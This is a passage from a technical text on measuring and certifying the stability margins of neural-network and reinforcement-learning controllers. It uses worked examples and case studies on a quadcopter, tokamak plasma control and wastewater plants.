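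The certificate does not cover delay, as Tsai and colleagues point out, so it cannot explain the difference at 60 ms. The cause may be that the second list also allowed gains for a response up to 1.6 times as fast as nominal, compared with 1.2 times for the first, since faster loops usually tolerate less delay. The two policies looked equally good in the normal runs, but inserting a single delay was enough to separate them.

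### When the search gives the wrong margin

Binary search assumes that if a loop survives one delay, it survives every shorter delay. Turchetta and colleagues treat this as known, but it is false for some simple linear loops. Take a lightly damped mass on a spring:

acceleration = −x − 0.1 × velocity + u, with u = −0.2 × (x measured d seconds ago)

The loop is stable for delays up to 0.53 seconds, unstable from 0.53 to 2.95 seconds, and stable again from 2.95 to 6.34 seconds. The mass takes about 6.3 seconds to complete one cycle. A correction that arrives a quarter of a cycle late pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving, while one that arrives three quarters of a cycle late opposes the motion and damps it.

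Suppose an experimenter runs a binary search over the 15 delays from 0.5 to 7.5 seconds in steps of half a second. The loop passes at 4.0 and 6.0 seconds, then fails at 7.0 and 6.5. The experimenter concludes that the loop tolerates a delay of 6.0 seconds, more than eleven times the true margin, because the search skipped the shorter delays at which the loop fails. Increasing the delay from zero and stopping at the first failure would have found the right answer in two tests, although this generally takes more tests than a binary search. Flexible structures vibrate in this way, so for them the slower search is worth the extra tests.

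Short runs cause a different error. At the margin, a deviation neither grows nor shrinks, and just beyond it the growth is too slow to notice in a short run. If a pendulum starts 0.5° from vertical and its deviation doubles every 1.7 seconds, it is still inside the 4° limit after 5 seconds and passes, although it would exceed 20° after about 9 seconds. Turchetta and colleagues argue that such slow failures are rare in practice because most controllers either settle or diverge quickly. That may be true of a controller picked at random, but a search for the margin converges on the settings where growth is slowest. A run three times as long can detect growth a third as fast, so longer runs reduce the error but don't remove it.

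The measured margin also depends on the starting deviation, as it did in the scalar loop, so it means little unless the range of starting deviations is reported with it.

### Stopping at a required margin

A bench pendulum that falls over can be set upright again. Deliberately destabilizing a reactor or an aircraft would be unacceptable, so engineers usually stop the test at the margin that the specification requires. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, reports that experienced engineers test nonlinear systems this way, raising the loop gain by 6 dB or more at selected operating points and accepting the controller if the loop stays stable. They run the same test in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, where the real controller drives a simulated plant. For delay, he suggests requiring a margin of around 10% of the time the plant takes to respond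 to a step.

This turns an open-ended search into one or two tests per operating point. It gives only a lower bound on the margin, which is all a specification requires. The test still carries risk, because a controller that falls short of the requirement will become unstable during it. An engineer can increase the gain gradually and watch for slower decay. This works in the scalar loop when deviations are small. At five times the nominal gain, each deviation alternates in sign and shrinks only to 70% of its size per sample, a clear warning of the limit at six times. There is no such warning when the loop starts at x = 3. At 1.5 times the nominal gain, the state is almost exactly zero after two samples, which looks like excellent control, but at 1.8 times it diverges.

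Sarhadi also tested a neural controller, trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that Shin and colleagues used, on a simulated underwater vehicle. In a small turn without rudder limits, its gain margin was 31.5 and its delay margin was 0.41 seconds. In a 20° turn with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, extra actuator dynamics, a disturbance and noise, the gain margin fell to 18.04 and the delay margin stayed the same. If these gain margins are in decibels, the unit in his definition, they correspond to factors of about 38 and 8. A simple proportional-derivative controller, which acts on the error and its rate of change, had a far larger gain margin of 69.55 in the small turn. Sarhadi measured that margin with small signals and an ideal actuator, and the controller still became unstable in the harder test. A version with a correction for rudder limits remained stable, so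 the limits were probably part of the cause.

Work from 2026 applies delay insertion to larger networks, often without searching for the point of failure. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) tested a network that steers a miniature car from camera images, using a simulated copy of the car and track. They delayed the images by up to 300 ms on four routes, and the car never left its route. The delay margin on these routes therefore exceeds 300 ms, but accuracy fell well before any failure. The average distance from the route was 2.2 cm without delay. On the most sensitive route, it rose from 2.5 cm to 11 or 12 cm once the delay exceeded 150 ms. The delay on a real wireless link varies, and Couto and colleagues note that their result holds only for a constant delay and a speed of 0.15 m/s, at which the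 car travels less than 5 cm in 300 ms.

*Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses a pendulum, this one on a moving board. The experimenters trained the policy entirely in simulation, tested it there with delays of 5 and 10 ms, both longer than the delay they had measured on the hardware, and then ran it on the real device without further training. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, but when the experimenters raised the inference latency to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially.

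Gain errors are less common in these tests, but *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) includes them in a benchmark for robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Most of the policies output a displacement from the current position, and they performed worse with a gain error. One outputs the absolute position that the arm should reach, and its success rate fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. If the arm covers only part of the distance, the next command still gives the same target, so the remaining error shrinks at each step. The policies also differ in their training data, so the type of output may not be the only cause of the difference.

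For many of these tasks, "stable" has no obvious meaning, so the experimenter has to define failure another way. Turchetta and colleagues noted that their procedure works with any pass-or-fail outcome. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests policies at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 5 control steps. A policy passes at a given delay only if 10,000 simulated runs show that its failure rate is below 5%. With no delay or noise, one policy for a simulated car completed its task in every run but exceeded its safety limit in 19.5% of them, so it failed the test even at zero delay.

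## A flexible rod on a cart: computing the margins of a neural network from a model

An engineer who has a model of the plant can compute margins instead of searching for them in bench tests. One way is to linearize the network at an operating point and apply the classical formulas. Another is to keep the network nonlinear and prove that the loop tolerates a stated amount of change, as Junnarkar and colleagues did for a simulated flexible rod on a cart.

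### Linearizing the network

The calculation begins with the operating point. The network affects where the loop settles, so the engineer has to solve for the steady state with the network connected. The Jacobian at that point is a matrix with the slope of every output with respect to every input, and the automatic differentiation software used in training computes it exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, u = W₂·tanh(W₁y + b₁) + b₂, the Jacobian is

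K = W₂ · D · W₁

where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh, one for each hidden neuron. The slope is 1 − tanh², so it is 1 for a neuron at zero and close to 0 for a saturated one.

The engineer then linearizes the plant at the same point to get a transfer function P(s), and breaks the loop at the actuator. A signal injected there returns through the plant and the network, so L(s) = −K·P(s), and all the margins follow from L. The minus sign is easy to lose, as in an aircraft example from Seiler and colleagues where one MATLAB command returns the loop for positive feedback, while the command that computes the margin requires the loop for negative feedback.

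One example is a 1.2 kg cart on a frictionless track. The policy reads the position p in meters and the velocity v in meters per second, and sets the force in newtons to u = −6·tanh(0.5p + 0.5v). At the target, both entries of the policy's Jacobian are −3, so L(s) = 2.5(1 + s)/s². If the track tilts and gravity pulls the cart with 4.8 N, the policy has to supply 4.8 N in the opposite direction to hold the cart still. The tanh then has magnitude 0.8 and slope 0.36, so both entries of the Jacobian shrink to 36% of their values at the target.

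| Steady force from the policy | Slope of tanh | Stable gain factors | Phase margin | Delay margin | Disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 1 | all above 0 | 69.5° | 0.45 s | 1.24 |
| 4.8 N | 0.36 | all above 0 | 49.7° | 0.74 s | 0.86 |
| 5.7 N | 0.0975 | all above 0 | 27.7° | 0.92 s | 0.48 |

The phase margin of 69.5° is correct on a level track but far too high for a steep one. The engineer therefore has to repeat the calculation over a grid of operating points, which takes little computation because each point needs only one Jacobian and one frequency plot. The grid should also cover changes in the plant's parameters. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, point out that such changes, for example a fault in a power network, can move the equilibrium, so the engineer must solve for it again before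 differentiating. Even a fine grid describes only small deviations from rest, and during a large or fast move the state may be far from every grid point.

The delay margin also depends on where the engineer breaks the loop. On the level track, the cart tolerates 0.45 seconds of extra delay at the actuator, 1.29 seconds at the position sensor alone, and 0.48 seconds at the velocity sensor alone. The engineer finds each sensor margin by breaking the loop at that sensor and leaving the other connected.

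A policy with memory has a hidden state, which must also be constant at the operating point. The engineer differentiates both the hidden-state update and the output with respect to the hidden state and the measurement. The four resulting matrices define a linear controller whose transfer function K(s) replaces the constant K. The engineer can also join the plant's state and the policy's hidden state into one vector, as Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) do in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*. After linearization, the sampled loop is stable at the operating point if every eigenvalue of the matrix that advances this vector has magnitude below one. If a policy has no hidden state but reads its last few measurements, its Jacobian has one block for each measurement, and each block enters K with its own delay.

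### Simultaneous changes and the disk margin

The cart's gain margin is infinite at all three operating points, so comparing gain margins does not show that the third is much weaker than the first. Separate gain and phase margins also don't account for simultaneous errors in both. Seiler and colleagues show measured frequency responses from many hard disk drives that differ from the design model in both gain and phase at high frequencies.

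To cover such errors, the disk margin multiplies the loop by a complex factor

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ)

where δ can be any complex number of size less than α. The possible values of f usually fill a disk around 1. The skew σ shifts this disk towards increases or decreases in gain, and σ = 0 treats them equally. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set. With S = 1/(1 + L), it equals

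α_max = 1 / (largest value of |S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2| over all frequencies ω)

In the symmetric case, a margin of α guarantees stability for any gain factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α), or for any phase shift up to 2·arctan(α/2). A margin of 2/3 thus covers any gain factor from 0.5 to 2, or any phase shift up to 36.9°, but the guaranteed phase tolerance drops to 29.9° if the gain is also 1.5 times too high. Venkataraman and Seiler reported disk margins for Doyle's plant as (2 + α)/(2 − α), so their learned policy's 1.009 corresponds to an α of about 0.009.

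The third-order loop from the introduction has a symmetric disk margin of 0.46. The formula also gives the smallest factor that destabilizes the loop, f = 1.128 − 0.483j, which is a gain 23% too high combined with a lag of 23°. An engineer can insert this factor into a detailed nonlinear simulation as a small filter and see how the loop responds.

Testing loops one at a time can mislead even more when the policy has several outputs. Seiler and colleagues give a simplified spinning satellite with two actuators. With either loop broken and the other closed, the satellite tolerates any positive gain and has 90° of phase margin. If f₁ and f₂ are the two actuator gains, the loop is stable only when

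f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0

The second term is zero if only one gain is wrong, so both single-loop tests show excellent margins. With gains of 0.9 and 1.1, the sum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. The multi-loop disk margin, which lets the factors vary independently, is 0.0997 and guarantees stability only for gains between 0.905 and 1.105. Computing it requires the structured singular value, a measure of the smallest combination of changes that destabilizes the loop. Exact values are hard to compute, but efficient algorithms give upper and lower bounds. In the aircraft example, the disk margin falls from 0.774 at the actuator alone to 0.428 when the vertical force and pitching moment may also be wrong.

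### Kinks in ReLU networks

Unlike a tanh network, a ReLU policy is not differentiable at the boundaries between its linear regions. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance from measurement y to its boundary is |w·y + b| divided by the length of w. Distances for neurons in deeper layers can be computed the same way, using the local slopes of the layers before them. The Jacobian at y is exact within the smallest of these distances.

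A ReLU has no derivative at its corner, but software still returns a value if the operating point lies there, usually by taking the slope at zero to be zero. In a ReLU network without biases, every neuron is at its corner when the measurement is zero. The computed Jacobian is then zero, and the margin calculation proceeds as if there were no controller.

Checking the slope on each side of the corner is better but can still give the wrong answer. Consider the plant x(k+1) = −0.9x(k−1) + u(k) under the policy u = −0.5x − ReLU(x), whose slope is −1.5 for positive x and −0.5 for negative x. With either slope alone, the loop is stable and oscillations decay by about 5% per sample. The upper gain margins are 1.27 for the slope of −1.5 and 3.8 for the slope of −0.5. Under the actual policy, however, starting from a previous state of 0 and a current state of 1, x goes to −1.5, −0.15, 1.43, −2.00,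 −0.28, 1.94, −2.66, −0.42, 2.60 and keeps growing. Switching between the slopes causes this growth, so at a corner the engineer needs a stability proof that covers switching.

### Certifying the network without linearizing it

Junnarkar and colleagues obtain such a proof by bounding each activation function, the tanh or ReLU inside a neuron. Their method has four steps.

1. Separate the network into its activation functions and a linear part that contains all the weights. Each activation turns an input v into an output w.
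2. Bound each activation by a sector. The graphs of tanh and ReLU both lie between the lines w = 0 and w = v, so w(v − w) ≥ 0 for every input.
3. Describe the plant uncertainty in the same way. The number δ from the disk margin becomes an unknown block with input v₀ and output w₀, and the integral of α²v₀² − w₀² over any run from time zero is never negative. The block may be nonlinear or change over time, so the result covers more than the classical disk margin.
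4. Search for a Lyapunov function V = zᵀXz, where z contains the states of the plant and the policy, and for non-negative weights λ, such that for all values of z and w

dV/dt + λ₀(α²v₀² − w₀²) + Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

Over a whole run the added terms sum to zero or more, so V cannot end higher than it began. Because the left side of the condition is quadratic in z and w, the condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. This matrix depends linearly on X and the weights λ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality, which a standard solver can check for a given network. Repeating the check with different values of α gives the largest margin that the method can certify.

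Training alternates between improving the reward and restoring the margin. After a reinforcement learning step changes the network's weights, the solver searches for an X and λ that certify the new network. If they exist, training continues. If not, the algorithm projects the network, replacing it with a nearby one it can certify.

The projection is difficult because the weights and X multiply each other, so the set of acceptable combinations is not convex and a solver may get stuck. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables so that the problem becomes convex with only λ₀ held fixed. Solving it gives a suitable X, a set of λ for the activations and, after converting back to the original variables, a certified network. That network may not be the closest one to the trained weights, so the algorithm then fixes X and λ and solves a second problem for the closest weights. The 2022 paper used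 the same kind of projection to guarantee stability without a specified margin, and showed that the change of variables loses nothing for a linear plant.

### Results for the rod on the cart

The cart weighs 1 kg and carries a flexible rod 1 m long with a 0.1 kg mass on top. The policy's only input is the position of the rod's tip, and it pushes the cart with up to 20 N. Junnarkar and colleagues required a symmetric disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 (3 dB either way) and 20° of phase. This is less than the usual requirement of 6 dB and 45°. The certified network had two internal states and 16 tanh activations. For comparison, they trained a linear controller with the same guarantee and two networks with no guarantee. Each run lasted 2 seconds and earned a reward between 0 and 4,000, which was higher when deviations and forces were smaller.

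| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The certified network recovered about half of the reward that the linear controller lost, averaged over three training runs per controller, all in simulation. The comparison doesn't show how much margin the unconstrained networks had. They might have met the requirement without a proof, or been as fragile as the policies on Doyle's plant.

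The guarantee also applies to a simpler plant than the one used in training. The training simulator modeled a flexible rod with four states, but the certificate used a rigid rod with two, to demonstrate design with a simple model. The published equations for the two models imply that the certificate doesn't extend to the flexible rod. At very high frequencies, the flexible rod's tip responds to the force with the opposite sign from the rigid rod's, and no factor within the certified disk reverses the sign. The trained policy may well stabilize the flexible rod, but the evidence for that comes only from the simulated runs. An engineer could instead certify the policy against the four-state model, which is also linear.

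The rigid model also omits the 20 N force limit, but the certificate covers part of its effect. When the policy commands 25 N and the actuator delivers 20 N, the actuator behaves as if its gain were 0.8, which is within the guaranteed range. The guarantee holds until the policy commands more than about 28.5 N.

### Limits of the method

The plant must be linear, apart from uncertainties and nonlinearities that the engineer can bound by quadratic constraints. Talukder and Kumar object that earlier methods of this type need bounds that hold for all states, and many plants have no such bounds. Their method bounds the slopes of the plant's nonlinear part only within a chosen region. It then computes how steep the policy may be, and any network within that limit stabilizes the plant over a range of parameters.

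The network in the rod experiment has no biases, because a bias could produce a force at zero error and shift the equilibrium. An engineer can sometimes avoid this restriction by measuring every signal as a deviation from the true equilibrium, since a shifted tanh still lies within the sector. But if holding the rod and cart at that equilibrium takes a steady force, any error in the actuator's gain shifts the equilibrium, and the proof no longer applies to the actual one.

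A loop can be stable even if it fails the check. Suppose the plant is next x = 0.8x + u and the policy has a slope of −0.3 for positive x and −2 for negative x. Starting from −1, x goes to 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and on towards zero, and it converges from every other starting point too. But the sector also allows a policy with a slope of −2 on both sides, which makes x change sign and grow in size by 20% at every sample. A proof based only on the sector would have to cover that policy as well, so no such proof exists.

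The amount of computation grows with the network. The matrix in the rod experiment has 21 rows: four for the states, one for the uncertainty and 16 for the activations. A policy with two layers of 256 neurons would need more than 500 rows, and during projection the solver also has to find all the network's weights. Talukder and Kumar criticize an earlier method because it solves such a problem at every training step, whereas they compute their slope limit before training starts. The stable-by-design policies of *React to Surprises* need no projection, so ordinary gradient methods can search among them.

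### Successors from 2026

The sector bound discards most of what the engineer knows about the network. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026), the verifier works on the actual network and plant equations, and quadratic constraints describe only the unknown part of the plant. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, divides a range of states and disturbances into boxes and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the stability condition in each. If the bound is too loose to show whether the condition holds in a box, the verifier divides that box further. During training, the algorithm searches for states that violate the condition and adjusts the policy and a Lyapunov-like function to remove the violations.

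In two numerical examples, this method certified regions of starting states up to 78 times larger than a matrix inequality did. The guarantee holds only inside that region, whereas the rod's certificate covers every starting state of its linear model. The verifier also skips a small neighborhood of the target, because it can prove only strict inequalities and both sides of the condition are zero at the target. Linearization is the natural way to check that neighborhood.

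*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) analyzes an already trained network without changing its weights. It compares the real loop, with its delays and unmodeled dynamics, to a reference loop that the engineer trusts, and computes upper bounds on both the accumulated and the largest difference between their outputs. The examples are a one-joint robot arm and a lander descending through an atmosphere. Unlike a gain or phase margin, the result bounds how far the plant can stray during a maneuver.

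### Replacing the network with a polynomial

Another approach is to fit a simpler formula to the trained policy and analyze the formula. If the formula and the plant are both polynomials, the engineer can use sum-of-squares optimization to search for a Lyapunov function. This method writes the required expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) used it to check stability and noted that if the plant is not polynomial, the approximation errors need separate treatment.

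The error of the fit matters just as much, because a proof about the formula applies to the network only if that error is bounded. Suppose that a policy is u = −0.3x + 0.02·sin(100x) and the fitted formula is u = −0.3x, so the two never differ by more than 0.02. On a plant where next x = 0.8x + u, the formula halves every deviation from the target x = 0 each sample. The real policy has a slope of +1.7 at zero, so small deviations grow by a factor of 2.5 per sample and the target is unstable. The bound on the error still proves that the state ends up within 0.04 of the target, because each sample halves x and adds at most 0.02.

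*Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) approximates a trained agent by a polynomial with linear and quadratic terms and applies Lyapunov analysis to the approximation. The resulting stability margin is given as thresholds on the plant's physical parameters, beyond which the controller no longer works effectively. An engineer can compare these directly with the range of conditions the machine will meet. The experimenters trained the agent on a detailed simulation, then ran it on the hardware without further training over a wide range of states and parameters. The results agreed with the analysis, which is good evidence for the conditions they tried. For the states in between, the conclusion still depends on how closely the polynomial follows the network.

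## A quadcopter and a tokamak: delay, sampling rate and latency

A delay margin, whether calculated or measured, is a number of seconds. To find out whether it is enough, an engineer has to add up the delays in the real loop:

- Dead time in the process. Water takes time to travel through the pipes of a wastewater plant, so the concentration arriving at one tank is the one that left another tank earlier, as *Convex Pollution Control of Wastewater Treatment Systems* (2025) notes.
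- Measurement delay. A chemical analyser can take minutes per sample. A simple noise filter with a time constant of 0.05 seconds delays slow signals by about 0.05 seconds.
- The sampling interval. A digital controller updates its output once per interval and holds it constant in between. The resulting staircase lags behind a smooth signal by about half an interval.
- Computing time. If the controller sends each result at the next update, this costs a full interval.
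- Network latency. It varies from message to message, which engineers call jitter. If a message gets lost, the actuator keeps the previous command for another interval.

Late measurements and late commands are equivalent, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both state. The engineer can therefore add the two delays, as long as all measurements are equally late.

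Since the margin counts only extra delay, the engineer should leave out any dead time that the model already includes.

The third-order loop from the opening section has a delay margin of 0.29 seconds. Suppose that its controller runs every 0.1 seconds, which adds 0.05 seconds of delay, and that the filter adds 0.05, computing 0.02 and the communication network 0.03. The total of 0.15 seconds uses about half of the margin. One lost message briefly raises the delay to 0.25 seconds, and two in a row raise it to 0.35. The margin applies to a constant delay, so briefly exceeding it does not necessarily destabilize the loop, and staying below it does not guarantee stability when the delay varies.

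### Eight samples near the target, none further out

The scalar loop from the opening section tolerates 8 samples of constant extra delay and fails at 9, but this limit depends only on the policy's slope near the target. The policy is much steeper beyond x = 2, so runs that start at larger values of x respond very differently to changes in timing.

| Change to the loop | Small deviations | Larger starts |
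|---|---|---|
| None | halve at every sample | converge up to 6.29 |
| One sample of extra delay | die out with some oscillation | 2.9 converges, 3 diverges |
| Sampling interval doubled | shrink to a tenth every two samples | converge up to 2.77 |
| New measurement only every eighth sample | grow by 8% every eight samples | diverge |

Doubling the sampling interval cuts the region of attraction by more than half. It still looks like an improvement in a small step test, because at the original interval deviations shrink only to a quarter of their size over two samples.

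In the last row, the delay varies because the policy keeps using its latest measurement, whose age rises from 0 to 7 samples and then resets to 0. The loop diverges, even though each of these delays would be harmless if it were constant and their average is only 3.5 samples. The half-interval rule fails here because it applies only to motions that are slow compared with the interval.

Random delays can also deliver several measurements at once or out of order, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent* points out. Suppose the scalar loop receives its measurements in batches of eight. If the policy always uses the newest one, the loop diverges as in the table. If the software feeds the batch to the policy in order, one measurement per sample, each is exactly 7 samples old when used and small deviations die out. Delaying every measurement equally can therefore be safer than always using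 the newest one.

### A network that makes a quadcopter hover

At the European Space Agency, Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018) calculated delay margins for 27 neural networks in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*. Each network steers a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. It sets the quadcopter's thrust and pitch rate based on the craft's position, velocity and tilt. The researchers computed power-optimal flights to a hovering point from 200,000 random starts, took 59 points from each flight, and trained the networks to imitate the optimal commands at those points.

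To find the delay margin, they linearized the loop at the hovering point and separated the plant's own dynamics, A_s, from the network's feedback, A_N. If the network acts on a state that is τ seconds old, deviations grow or decay at rates λ that satisfy

det(A_s + A_N·e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

Without delay this is an ordinary eigenvalue problem, and all 27 loops were stable. With delay the equation has infinitely many solutions, so a numerical solver needs a good starting guess. Izzo and colleagues got one by replacing the delay with a ratio of two fifth-order polynomials, known as a Padé approximation, which makes the problem an ordinary eigenvalue problem again. They then increased τ from zero until the first solution corresponded to a growing disturbance, which avoids the error that a binary search can make.

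| Hidden layers | 50 neurons per layer | 100 neurons | 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 s | 0.140 s | 0.134 s |
| 2 | 0.034 s | 0.029 s | 0.026 s |
| 3 | 0.023 s | 0.022 s | 0.024 s |
| 6 | 0.039 s | 0.091 s | 0.043 s |
| 9 | 0.091 s | 0.047 s | 0.024 s |

The networks with one hidden layer tolerated by far the most delay, although they imitated least accurately, with average errors about three to five times those of deeper networks of the same width. Among the deeper networks, margins ranged from 0.022 to 0.091 seconds with no clear pattern. The table gives one margin per architecture, and Izzo and colleagues note that repeated training can produce different weights, so some of this scatter may be due to chance. The gap between one layer and several is more convincing because it appears at all three widths. A possible cause is that the optimal command jumps at the hovering point.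 A more accurate network may reproduce the jump with a steeper slope, and steep slopes usually reduce tolerance to delay.

The difference would matter on a real aircraft. A controller that runs 50 times a second and sends each command at the next update adds about 30 milliseconds of delay. That exceeds the delay margins of seven of the 24 deeper networks but is less than a quarter of any one-layer network's margin. In the model, the pitch rate can also change instantly, so the same margin must cover the time real rotors need to change speed.

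These margins apply only near hovering. For a 4-meter sideways flight, Izzo and colleagues expanded the final state as a seventh-order polynomial in the deviation from the original starting state. The result indicated that the quadcopter reaches the hovering point from any start within about 0.1 of the original one, in the units of the state. The calculation assumed no delay and used a finite-order expansion over a finite time, so it is strong numerical evidence rather than a proof.

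### Holding a plasma in place on EXL-50U

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a ring of hot plasma. Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes its height unstable, so any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a control coil pushes back. Of 251 recent discharges (single plasma pulses) of the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions.

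In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to set the coil voltage from the plasma's vertical displacement alone. The reward at each step was the reduction in that displacement. The simulator combined circuit equations for the coils, vessel and plasma with data from real discharges, and replaced its linear model every 10 milliseconds to follow the changing plasma. The controller acted every 0.1 milliseconds.

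In the simulated comparisons, every controller faced a limit of 190 volts in either direction, a position sensor that read 20% too high and had a constant bias, noise correlated from one sample to the next, and a measurement delay of 1 millisecond. The simulator updated the coil's power supply 2,000 times a second, which added roughly 0.25 milliseconds of delay, and holding the controller's output between updates added 0.05 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from measurement, so a faster control rate would barely reduce it.

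The researchers designed or trained all the model-based controllers on one discharge and tested them on a reconstruction of another, where the target height rose to 50 mm and returned within 250 ms. PID, the machine's usual controller, acts on the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The two versions in the table with integral action also respond to accumulated error.

| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | RMS coil voltage |
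|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral action | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy with integral action | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The plain learned policy used about a third less voltage than PID but had twice the time-weighted error. With integral action, it had the lowest error of the five controllers. LQR used a two-state model while the policy trained on the full 386-state plant, so the comparison between them partly reflects the difference in models. The policy with integral action settled within 10 to 19 milliseconds on all four reconstructed discharges without retraining.

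A learned policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Average errors were typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage every time. PID always came first, so changes in the plasma could account for part of the difference. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control as the plasma current began to fall, and the plasma drifted off target with growing oscillations.

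The study tests only one fixed delay, and Xing and colleagues leave a careful treatment of delay to future work. The real discharges show that the policy tolerated the machine's delay under those conditions, but not how much more delay it could have tolerated. This margin depends on how fast the instability grows. For the simplest unstable plant, in which a deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every T seconds, a proportional controller cannot stabilize the loop at any gain once the delay reaches T. A delay sweep would therefore have to vary the growth rate too.

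The simulator had a large gain error. To match two real discharges under PID control, the researchers had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other. Without this correction and the added noise, one simulation tended towards loss of control, while the real plasma only oscillated. A delay margin computed from the uncorrected model would have been unreliable.

### Process loops: dead times of seconds to hours

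Process plants are slower but not necessarily easier to control, because dead time can be long compared with the other time scales in the loop. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a process with 10 seconds of dead time and a sampling interval of 1 second, so at any time the last ten commands have not yet taken effect. In *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025), a model-based controller updates its outputs every 20 minutes, and holding them constant between updates adds about 10 minutes of delay by itself.

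A policy controlling a plant with delay needs a record of its past actions because some of those commands have not yet taken effect. For example, suppose a plant follows next x = 0.8x + u with two samples of dead time, and x currently reads 1. If the last two commands were zero, x will be 0.64 by the time a new command takes effect. If they were −0.3 and −0.24, x will be 0.16. The right command differs, but a policy that receives only the reading has to give the same one in both cases. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, describes this as a loss of the Markov property, the assumption that the current state and action determine what happens next. Adding recent actions and measurements to the policy's input restores the property, but the larger input slows learning. A recurrent network can store the history in its hidden state instead, but is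 harder to train.

In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment*, Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on a simulated plant that removes phosphorus by adding metal salts at two points. The policy received the past doses over a period as long as the longest delay, along with indicators of the current delays. They trained one policy without delay, one with a constant delay and one with random delays. Both policies trained with delay earned more reward than the one trained without it. The policy trained with random delays did best, reducing phosphorus discharge by 36% and costs by 9% compared with conventional control. The simulator was a neural network fitted to two years of data from a Danish plant, so its response to late doses is only as reliable as those records. The results also measure performance, which can improve on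 average without the policy tolerating a longer delay.

Randomizing the dead time in training helps only if the range is wide enough. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) tunes a PID controller for a process with a dead time of one time unit, and adds a small random error to the dead time in each training episode. The initial settings come from the SIMC tuning rule, which in its usual form gives this process a loop transfer function of 0.5e^(−s)/s. That loop tolerates 2.14 further units of dead time before becoming unstable. The small errors never come near this limit, so they do little to make training increase it. In a real plant the dead time can change much more, since it also depends on the flow.

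A learned policy is tied to its sampling interval in other ways. If it outputs changes in a valve's position and runs every 60 seconds instead of every 10, the same outputs move the valve at a sixth of the speed. If it judges trends from the difference between its last two readings, the same trend looks six times as steep. A list of ten past actions covers 10 seconds of dead time at a 1-second interval but only 5 seconds at a 0.5-second interval. Running the policy faster than in training can therefore make it perform worse, even though the hold adds less delay. Very short intervals can also make training unstable, which is why *Neural Operator based Reinforcement Learning for Control of first-order PDEs* (2025) holds each action for 100 simulation steps.

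### A test matrix

The following tests cover these failures. They use the trained policy with its weights unchanged.

| Vary | Settings | What a failure would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant extra delay | from zero upwards, one interval at a time, to twice the expected total | too small a delay margin |
| Sampling interval | half, normal, double and four times | behavior tied to the training interval |
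| Jitter | delays replayed from a log of the real network, then the same messages at a constant delay | sensitivity to variation rather than to average delay |
| Lost messages | 1, 2, 4 and 8 in a row | too long a hold on old data |
| Process dead time | half to double the value used in training | predictions that depend on the trained value |
| Several at once | longest delay with noise, actuator limits and the highest plant gain | interactions that the separate tests miss |

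Each test needs both small and large starting deviations, at every important operating point.

Testing several problems at once can also change which controller looks better. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared four learned controllers with a linear one on four plants, using ten measures that included gain and delay margins. The linear controller was often competitive, but it became unstable when a test combined actuator limits with dynamics missing from the model, while all four learned controllers remained stable. The linear controller used the same design weights for every plant, so a version tuned for that plant might have remained stable too.

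## Plasma current in the TCV tokamak: steady-state offset without integral action

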